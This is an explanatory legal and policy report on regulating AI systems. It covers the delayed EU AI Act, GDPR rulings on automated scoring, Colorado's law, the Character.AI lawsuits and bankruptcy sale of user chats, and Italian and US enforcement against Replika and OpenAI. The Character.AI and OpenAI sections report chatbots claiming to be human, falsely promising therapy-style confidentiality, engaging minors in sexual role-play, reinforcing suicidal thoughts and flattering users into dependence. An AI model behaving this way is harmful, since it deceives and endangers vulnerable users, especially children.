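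The amendment simplifies some procedures and gives the standards bodies sixteen more months, but it does not make the new date depend on their work. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them in December 2027 unless lawmakers intervene again, and companies have now seen that lawmakers are willing to do so.

### What organisations do when nobody makes them

A December 2025 report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights offers some evidence of how organisations behave when they have no duty to assess effects on rights. Researchers interviewed 38 people about AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden: 11 from providers, 10 from deployers, five from organisations that were both, and 12 experts. They worked in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public in short interviews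 or small focus groups.

None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They checked data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some looked for bias. One provider of AI for employment held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data and said these worked as a risk management system, although nobody called them one. A deployer in the same field had measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies. Another provider said its customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights for it to write internal guidelines.

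Respondents often overlooked rights in their own fields. None in education mentioned the right to education, and none in public benefits mentioned the right to social security. Many relied on human oversight to catch mistakes. The agency cautions that this does not work if the people overseeing the system trust it too readily, which is known as automation bias.

The study is small, with only four of the providers and deployers working in employment and five in education, and the agency does not claim that they represent their fields. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, when the assessment was not yet compulsory and had no official template, so nobody was neglecting a legal duty. Because the interviewees are anonymous, outsiders cannot easily check their accounts. The agency had trouble finding people willing to talk, and those who agreed may well have been more confident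 about their practices than those who refused, in which case practice in general is worse than the interviews suggest. The public discussions covered AI in education, employment and policing, but not benefits.

These findings support both sides of the argument over the delay. Organisations were not ready for Article 27, and several asked for templates and training. But the agency had already found a similar focus on data protection and technical matters in 2020. Since then, interviewees had become more aware of discrimination but did not always assess it better. More time did little by itself, so it is doubtful that another sixteen months will help without guidance.

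### What applies already

The Act's transparency rules started on time. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that these rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A student who asks a university chatbot about admission must be able to tell that it is a chatbot. Where the Act still allows a company to score people's emotions, the company must tell them it is doing so. These rules do little for an applicant whose CV is ranked by a program, because the applicant never interacts with it.

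Some of the amendment's changes could help vulnerable users. Under strict conditions, the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as data on disability or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. An employer could now check whether its hiring tool rejects disabled applicants more often than others, but the new article creates no obligation to do so. The amendment also confirms that equality bodies can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work.

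Other changes weaken the Act. Companies and public bodies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, only to "support the development" of their knowledge. A provider that uses the filter must still enter its system in the EU database and keep its full assessment for the authorities, but it no longer has to publish a summary of why it considers the system low-risk. An applicant or a charity that suspects a wrong classification will therefore have less public information to check.

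### Data protection law in the meantime

Until the high-risk rules apply, the GDPR is the most useful European law for someone who wants to know how software assessed her. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone. Article 15 lets her request a copy of her data and, if such a decision was made, meaningful information about the logic behind it. The organisation normally has one month to answer, which it can extend by two more. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have considerably strengthened these rights.

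The first ruling came on 7 December 2023. A bank in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court rejected that argument for cases in which the lender draws strongly on the score, because otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation. The bank did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to disclose it.

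The reasoning extends beyond credit to hiring. If a testing company scores job applicants and employers almost always reject those with low scores, the testing company may legally be making the decision. It is less clear how often employers would have to follow the scores for this to apply. The German court had told the Court of Justice that a poor credit score led to refusal in almost all cases. A recruiter who regularly overrules the scores would be in a stronger position than the bank.

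The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, of 27 February 2025, deals with what the person must then be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough. The credit agency could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling sent the case back to a court in Vienna without giving the customer a phone contract or compensation.

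This is close to what Article 86 would provide, and a rejected applicant can already use it. The main gap is in decisions that a person reviews. If an official at the care agency genuinely reviews the software's score before cutting the woman's hours, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does the right to an explanation that depends on it. She can still obtain her data, including the score, and national administrative law may entitle her to reasons. Article 86 would close the gap because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output.

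The Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR. It presented this proposal alongside the AI amendment in November 2025, according to the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, and lawmakers dealt with the AI amendment first. The GDPR proposal would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a person could have made the decision. An employer with thousands of applications could then defend full automation more easily, although applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention. The proposal would also let organisations refuse data requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This could hurt an applicant who wants her data mainly as evidence for a discrimination claim.

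### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the closest American equivalent of the high-risk rules in May 2024. Its AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as education, jobs, housing and essential government services. Companies that used AI systems in these decisions would have had to assess the systems' impact every year. They would also have had to notify people before a decision and give anyone it went against the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

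None of this took effect. The law was due to start in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court, where a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, the legal news site LawFuel reports. Legislators voted to replace the law with SB 26-189, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's agreement to delay its own rules and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the influences on Colorado's change of course.

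ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. An individual applicant loses less than the cuts suggest, because she keeps notice and human review, the parts she would have used herself. The larger loss is in prevention, since companies no longer have to look for discrimination before anyone complains.

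SB 26-189 applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, eleven months before the postponed European rules. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the state attorney general must adopt detailed disclosure rules by the same date. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant who never receives the notice cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to 20,000 dollars per violation.

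## Character.AI, its young users and its bankruptcy

In 2024, families began to sue the makers of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. They had no law written for AI to rely on, so they used product liability, negligence and consumer law. Several had agreed settlements by January 2026. Nine months later the company was bankrupt, and a court in Delaware had to decide who could buy the conversations that millions of people had typed into the app.

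### The product and the complaints about its design

Former Google researchers founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2021. Users create characters with their own personalities and can publish them for others to talk to, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Many users role-play with characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The characters include celebrities, children's cartoon figures and some that present themselves as therapists or doctors. Government lawyers told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the app had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

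Families and state officials object mainly to how the company designed the app. The characters talk like people and may claim to be people. In *The Ticker Tape*, a November 2026 essay, University of Leicester law professor Phillips describes asking several characters whether they were human. One playing Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". An adult would probably take that as part of the game, but a lonely thirteen-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months might believe it.

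The families also allege that the characters engaged in sexual role-play with children and responded to talk of suicide in ways that made it worse. They say the company did too little to find out its users' ages or to warn parents. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) makes similar claims in a lawsuit and also alleges that the app exposes minors to violence and drug use and isolates them from other people.

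### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, especially one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court. Google had rehired the founders that August and licensed the company's technology. Garcia's complaint alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

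Garcia's most important legal theory was strict product liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective design or a missing warning even if it was not careless. She also claimed negligence, wrongful death and a breach of Florida's law on deceptive practices, the last partly because some characters posed as licensed therapists. But American courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. The parents of a child who imitates a film, for example, cannot normally sue the studio as they could sue the maker of a faulty car seat. So Garcia had to show that her complaint was about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not just about what a character had written.

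The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and compared the app to video games and other expressive media. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but kept Google in the case.

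Judge Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbots' output was speech, which left the company free to argue the point again with evidence. Some news reports overstated this as a ruling that chatbots have no free speech protection. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

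In June 2025 the company asked for permission to appeal immediately. It argued that the order could affect the ability of "millions of Americans" to obtain information through AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). No appeals court ruled on the question before the case settled, so the order is one trial judge's view, which other courts can follow or ignore.

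Other families had sued by then. The newsletter article *Character AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures* describes two cases in Texas. In one, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old with autism to consider killing his parents for limiting his screen time. The other concerned sexualised chats with an 11-year-old girl. Families brought three more cases in Colorado and New York in September 2025, according to Law360's page on *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

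In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and those of families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they did not publish. Garcia's case formally ended in October 2026, two years after she sued. The families presumably received money, and settling spared them a trial about their children's last months followed by years of appeals. But no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective.

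### What the company changed

In the week Garcia sued, the company announced a reminder after an hour of use, a clearer notice that characters are not real people, and changes meant to keep suggestive content away from minors. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and activity summaries for parents in March 2025. On 29 October 2025 it announced the largest change, that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat within a month, and said it would start checking ages more seriously. In 2026 it outlined further measures, including help for users who mention self-harm and closer monitoring of conversations.

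In a statement that Giella quotes, the company called ending open-ended chat for minors one of several "extraordinary steps" and said it was, in many respects, more conservative than what its competitors did. That is fair, since the company removed the feature that the families blamed, which is more than many regulators obtain. But it did so 20 months after Sewell's death and after a year of litigation.

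The limits were also voluntary. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A court order or a public settlement with a state could have made the limits binding, but neither existed when the company ran out of money.

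### California's companion chatbot law

California was the first state to pass a law that protects users of companion chatbots and lets them sue for damages. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a person's social needs, except customer service bots and some video game characters. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. It must publish the details of this procedure.

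The operator has further duties if it knows that a user is a minor. It must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A company that never checks ages can say that it did not know a user was a minor. On the day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

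Anyone injured by an operator's violation of the law can sue for an order to stop, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not define how to count violations. Suppose a fourteen-year-old uses an app for long stretches on a hundred evenings and never receives the required reminder. She could claim at least $100,000 if every missed reminder counts as a violation, but the minimum is $1,000 if the operator's failure counts only once. She would also have to prove that the missing reminders injured her, which is harder than proving that she never received them.

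Garcia could not have used the law, because her son died almost two years before it took effect. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a private claimant receiving an award under it. But the states have cited companion chatbot laws in trying to attach conditions to the sale of Character.AI.

### Regulators before the bankruptcy

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from users' attention, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and handle users' conversations. The Commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It appears not to have published a report by early December 2026. A similar study of social media and video companies took almost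 four years, so the delay is not unusual. Even a damning report would not directly help users, because the Commission would have to bring a separate case to force a company to change.

States moved sooner. Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case by a state. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, Kentucky's main claims are that the company failed to check ages or obtain parents' consent, and that it used conversations to improve its language model while hiding what it did with children's data. The state wants damages and a court order to change these practices. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) also sued, through the board that licenses the state's doctors. Neither state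 had won a judgment when the company filed for bankruptcy.

### Why the company failed

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's accounts suggest that the lawsuits against it were not the main cause.

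Character.AI spent 56.1 million dollars on computing power from January to August 2026, or about 7 million a month, according to press reports of Adams's court declaration collected in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its monthly revenue had never exceeded 5.3 million, so even its best month would not have covered the average monthly computing bill for 2026, let alone salaries. The lawsuits and investigations worsened the company's position and probably made investors less willing to rescue it.

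The company filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. According to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to sell its property "free and clear" of claims, so that a buyer would receive the app without its debts and lawsuits. The original timetable allowed less than two months from the filing to the auction.

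### The fight over users' conversations

The company's most sensitive asset was its user data. The sale was to include more than 21 million US accounts and their chats, with more than 2.1 million of the accounts registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that it would also have included internet addresses, location data and the risk scores the company gave users it had flagged. Some of these users had told "therapist" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

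Many users had reason to think that nobody else would read their chats. When consumer groups tested a therapist character, it promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes a statement in which the states point out that the company's privacy policy told users "we do not sell personal information". But the policy allowed the company to transfer personal data if someone bought the business.

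Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer, on matters such as child safety, age checks and privacy. The company then published a standard contract for bidders that contained none of them, as Rijo (2026) shows in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The states had also objected to the auction rules. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on 4 November.

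The states did better on a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect people's data. Congress created the role in 2005, after the bankrupt retailer Toysmart tried to sell data about its customers and their children despite promising never to share it. A Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have that data destroyed. Under the law, if a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to pass personal data to outsiders, the company may sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or after an ombudsman has reviewed the sale and the court has approved it.

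The privacy policy that counts is the one in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing, so a struggling company has a reason to loosen its policy before it files. Character Technologies updated its policy on 1 July 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the branch of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to disclose the earlier versions and how it had told users about the changes. The Justice Department and the states both asked the court for an ombudsman.

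A company that wants to avoid an ombudsman can argue that its policy already permits the sale of customer data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it at first planned not to ask for an ombudsman, according to White and Williams' *Data for Sale*. It had a better argument than Character Technologies because, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found, every version of its privacy statement since 2007 had told customers that it might sell their data along with the business and that the statement would bind the buyer.

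In the Character.AI case, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the Justice Department chose the data privacy lawyer Lucy Thomson, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, Nguyen's (2026) announcement for Oregon's Department of Justice. Thomson had reviewed the sale of Publishers Clearing House, a sweepstakes and marketing company, the year before. The court approved that sale with specific rules on consumer data, according to Chapter11Cases' *Court Approves Sale of Publishers Clearing House in $7.1 Million Bankruptcy Deal*. But an ombudsman can only advise, and Thomson's appointment was filed with the court on 18 November, 13 days before the auction.

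### The auction and its prices

Disney offered 20 million dollars for a permanent licence to some of Character Technologies' technology and for certain legal claims. That deal would not have kept the app running. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered on 13 November, offered 10 million dollars in cash for nearly everything else and became the opening bidder the next day. Character Technologies asked to keep its financial backer secret. The judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

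The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contained assurances from Character Technologies about users' consent, age checks and minors. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, these assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments of its own for afterwards. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive data.

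On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration" (Character.AI Team, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives a lower price of $24.7 million. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) explains that the bid consisted of $24.7 million in cash and more than $7 million in other forms, so both figures are correct. Disney's $20 million is a separate transaction, and the $10 million in November reports was only the opening bid.

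The company also stated in the announcement that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. This was the states' biggest success so far. Eight days earlier, they had still been fighting a sale that included all of these accounts and data. The cash price more than doubled between the opening and final bids even though the buyer would receive fewer accounts, so protecting the children's data did not ruin the sale, though it is impossible to tell whether it lowered the price.

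The exclusion leaves several groups of young people exposed. Someone who joined at 15 and has turned 18 may have an adult account full of conversations from childhood. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users "created when they were minors", which would cover these chats, but the company's announcement refers only to users under 18. A child who entered a false date of birth also looks like an adult in the records. The company did not say whether it would delete the children's data that it keeps.

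The sale also includes the company's language models, which it acknowledges training on users' conversations. Jones argues that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has learned from them. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy such models, including a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children. But in those cases the Commission had accused the companies of collecting the data unlawfully and obtained an order. Nobody has yet proved that Character Technologies collected data unlawfully, and a bankruptcy judge with a sale to approve by the end of the year has little time to investigate.

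The court had not approved either sale by 5 December. The hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around 31 December. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, another bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the app.

### Where bankruptcy leaves an injured user

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private lawsuits against the company. A family whose case had not settled by 12 October must instead file a claim and wait with the company's other creditors. States can continue lawsuits that enforce consumer protection law, so Kentucky can still seek a court order, but it cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy.

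Bankruptcy law ranks creditors. Lenders with security over particular property take the proceeds of that property first. The lawyers, advisers and suppliers who keep the business going during the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors come last. This group normally includes injured users, and even an injured child has no priority over an unpaid supplier. The supplier has an advantage, because its invoice states an amount, whereas the child's family must first establish that the company is liable and for how much.

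Little money is available. The two winning bids include at most $44.7 million in cash, and Disney may have paid part of its share in advance. The company owed more than $50 million when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 to $9 million a month in August, a rate that would add up to more than $20 million between the filing and the end of the year. If $10 million were left for unsecured creditors with claims of $50 million, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and a family with a claim of $2 million would get $400,000. Any part of the January settlements that the company itself still owed would be paid at the same rate. Families may recover more from an insurer or Google, neither of which is bankrupt.

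Protecting users' privacy also conflicts with compensating injured users. In bankruptcy the archive of conversations is property, and its value goes to the creditors, who include the injured families. The users who wrote the conversations receive nothing for them. A rule that makes the data less useful to a buyer protects millions of users but may reduce the money available to the few seeking compensation.

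Smirks and Pangs's November contract requires a court order finding that the company has no liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale closes. A strong precedent supports such an order. In 2003 the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court held that American Airlines could buy the bankrupt airline TWA free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees. But a sale order may not protect the buyer against people who had no proper notice of the bankruptcy, a limit that another appeals court applied to General Motors in 2016. A teenager who has not yet connected an injury with the app, or whose parents never knew about the account, might be able to argue that they had no such notice.

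After the sale, California's rules on reminders and crisis referrals will apply to the buyer as they do to any other operator, and so will federal law on the data of children under 13. A sale order may not protect the buyer if it uses data that the company collected or transferred illegally, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *The New Distressed Asset*. The company says the buyer is committed to its existing safety and privacy standards, but no known term of the sale requires the buyer to keep teenagers out of open-ended chat.

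Lawyers and privacy experts are less sure about the old privacy promises. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the earlier policy would bind a buyer, though the buyer could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for an incentive. The November contract contained no such commitment and would free the buyer from obligations it had not accepted. Unless Judge Shannon writes the promises into his order, a user who wants to enforce them may have to persuade a regulator to argue that breaking them is deceptive.

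## Regulators against Replika and ChatGPT

Character.AI's users depended mainly on families willing to sue. A regulator can act without a complaint and before anyone has proved an injury. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did so in 2023 against two American chatbots, Replika and ChatGPT, under the GDPR. Between June and October 2026, nine US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly under decades-old consumer protection laws.

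### Replika

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, lets users create a virtual companion and choose whether it should be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, after press reports and some checks of its own, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order amounted to a ban, and Luka closed the app to Italian users.

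The authority explained its findings two years later in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025). It judged Luka's practices as they stood on the day of the block and found breaches in three areas.

The GDPR requires a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for everything a company does with personal data. Luka's privacy policy mentioned a few possible bases without linking them to particular uses, and gave none for using chats to develop its language model. Luka later submitted an assessment that separated these uses, but it had no clear date, so it could not show that Luka had done this work before the block. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to prove that it complies, so missing evidence counts against it.

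The policy also failed on transparency. It was available only in English, did not specify how long Luka kept data, and could mislead users about whether their data went to the United States. In it, Luka told children under 13 not to submit data but never clearly stated that the app was for adults, so a fifteen-year-old who read it would have had no reason to think she was excluded.

Luka also did not check ages. It asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender. A child who told the chatbot her age could keep using it, and its replies could be sexually explicit. The Garante mentioned reports from abroad of self-harm linked to the app, but it could act without finding an injured child in Italy because Luka had done nothing about an obvious risk.

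The Garante dropped one charge against Luka because it decided that the GDPR's special rules on children's consent to online services did not apply, as Luka did not offer Replika to minors. So a company can avoid those rules by formally excluding children, although it must still take steps to keep them out.

In June 2023 the Garante suspended the block on condition that Luka fix these problems. Luka added a date-of-birth check and a 24-hour wait for anyone who failed it, and stopped offering sexual conversations to new users. In February 2024 a new privacy policy gave a legal basis for each use of data. These were improvements, but when the Garante tested the age check again, it was still easy to get round. A child could register with a false date of birth, enter the real one afterwards and keep the account. She could also avoid the 24-hour wait by using a private browser window and another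 email address. If she told the chatbot she was under 18, the app only asked her to confirm that she was over 18.

The Garante fined Luka 5 million euros on 10 April 2025, 26 months after the block, and gave it 30 days to correct the remaining faults. Luka appealed. Garante Privacy's press release on the fine, *AI*, carries a note that the appeal is pending, and the authority has redacted the passages on the penalty in the published decision. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a ruling or payment.

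Along with the fine, the authority announced a second investigation, into how Luka trained its model. In July 2026 it also fined the maker of Character.AI 158,000 euros, partly over its protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. American regulators have been slower to act on Replika. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* describes a 67-page complaint that three advocacy groups sent to the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025, but no public action seems to have followed.

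### ChatGPT and the Court of Rome

The Garante blocked ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at the service. OpenAI restored access in Italy within weeks. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the company made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used for training. OpenAI also introduced an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes these changes to the block and calls it doubtful that OpenAI would have made them voluntarily.

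Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), issued 19 months after the block, ordered OpenAI to pay a fine of 15 million euros and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The authority found that OpenAI had started training its models without identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had no system for checking ages. OpenAI had also failed to report the data breach to the Garante and to run a campaign the authority had ordered earlier. The company called the fine "disproportionate", according to Associated Press' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and went to court.

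OpenAI never had to pay the fine. In March 2025 a judge suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision and released the guarantee. It did so because the wrong country's authority had imposed the fine, not because of how OpenAI treated people's data.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose data processing affects several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. A company without an EU establishment can face every national authority separately. OpenAI still had no EU establishment when the Garante began formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante sent the Irish authority the material on continuing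 breaches, but kept the cases about breaches it considered finished before that date.

The court accepted that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but held that it should then have transferred the whole case to the new lead authority. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR. Under that opinion, an open case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches. The judge replied that the opinion described the problem as arising "mainly" in such cases, which does not exclude others, and that nobody should have to determine the kind of breach before knowing who may investigate it.

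There is a good argument for this rule, because it gives a clear date and is meant to stop two authorities from claiming the same case or all of them from leaving it to someone else. Other national authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland. But the rule also lets a company move an ongoing investigation to a new authority by opening an office, and that authority may take years to reach a decision or never reach one. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches. When the Cross-Border Data Forum reviewed enforcement in March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. There appears to have been no Irish decision since then, and no report that the Garante has appealed.

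Whether OpenAI broke the GDPR in 2023 therefore remains undecided. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court never examined the question. The Cross-Border Data Forum article considers the Garante's findings difficult to contest, though its author had doubted that the fine was proportionate. An Italian parent seeking damages because a child used ChatGPT without an age check can no longer rely on a valid decision against the company and would have to prove the breach from the beginning.

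Luka had tried a similar defence, telling the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority responsible. But it gave neither the name nor the address of a Dutch company. The Rome judgment should not help Luka unless it can prove on appeal that the establishment existed before April 2025.

### Arizona's case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it harmed children and misled adults. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, writes that they filed separately because they want local juries. No claim has reached trial, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them by early December. The states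 have so far relied mostly on chat logs and whistleblower accounts.

Arizona is suing under its Consumer Fraud Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. The state does not have to prove that a particular person believed a false claim or lost money. Arizona courts ask whether a claim would mislead the least sophisticated reader, a test that protects vulnerable users better than the EU's, which assumes a reasonably observant average consumer. To decide whether a practice is unfair, the courts can follow the federal standard, which would require the state to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh.

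Zweifel-Keegan's summary of the complaint lists five counts, one of which alleges false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and age ratings in app stores. Arizona has to identify each statement and show that it was untrue or misleading. If OpenAI said that people supervised certain conversations, its records should show whether they did. A general assurance of safety is much harder to disprove, and OpenAI can argue that no reasonable customer takes it as a guarantee.

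In another count, Arizona alleges that OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own interests. The examples it gives are a humanlike manner and sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user), which allegedly made people dependent on the chatbot. The state must show that these facts mattered to consumers and that OpenAI withheld them intending people to rely on its silence. Internal documents, if they exist, could prove that. But OpenAI publicly withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 and explained why, so it will be harder to show that the company concealed the problem after that.

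Arizona's count on unfair design is the closest to the Garante's complaint about age checks. It alleges that OpenAI built a dangerous and addictive product without adequate age verification or testing. The missing check was itself a breach in Italy, but Arizona has to connect it to a substantial injury, for instance by showing that children received replies about self-harm that a working check would have prevented. The state should find it easier to show that a thirteen-year-old could not reasonably avoid the harm than that an adult couldn't. OpenAI will probably point to the millions of people who use ChatGPT without trouble, and the court would have to weigh their benefit against the injuries.

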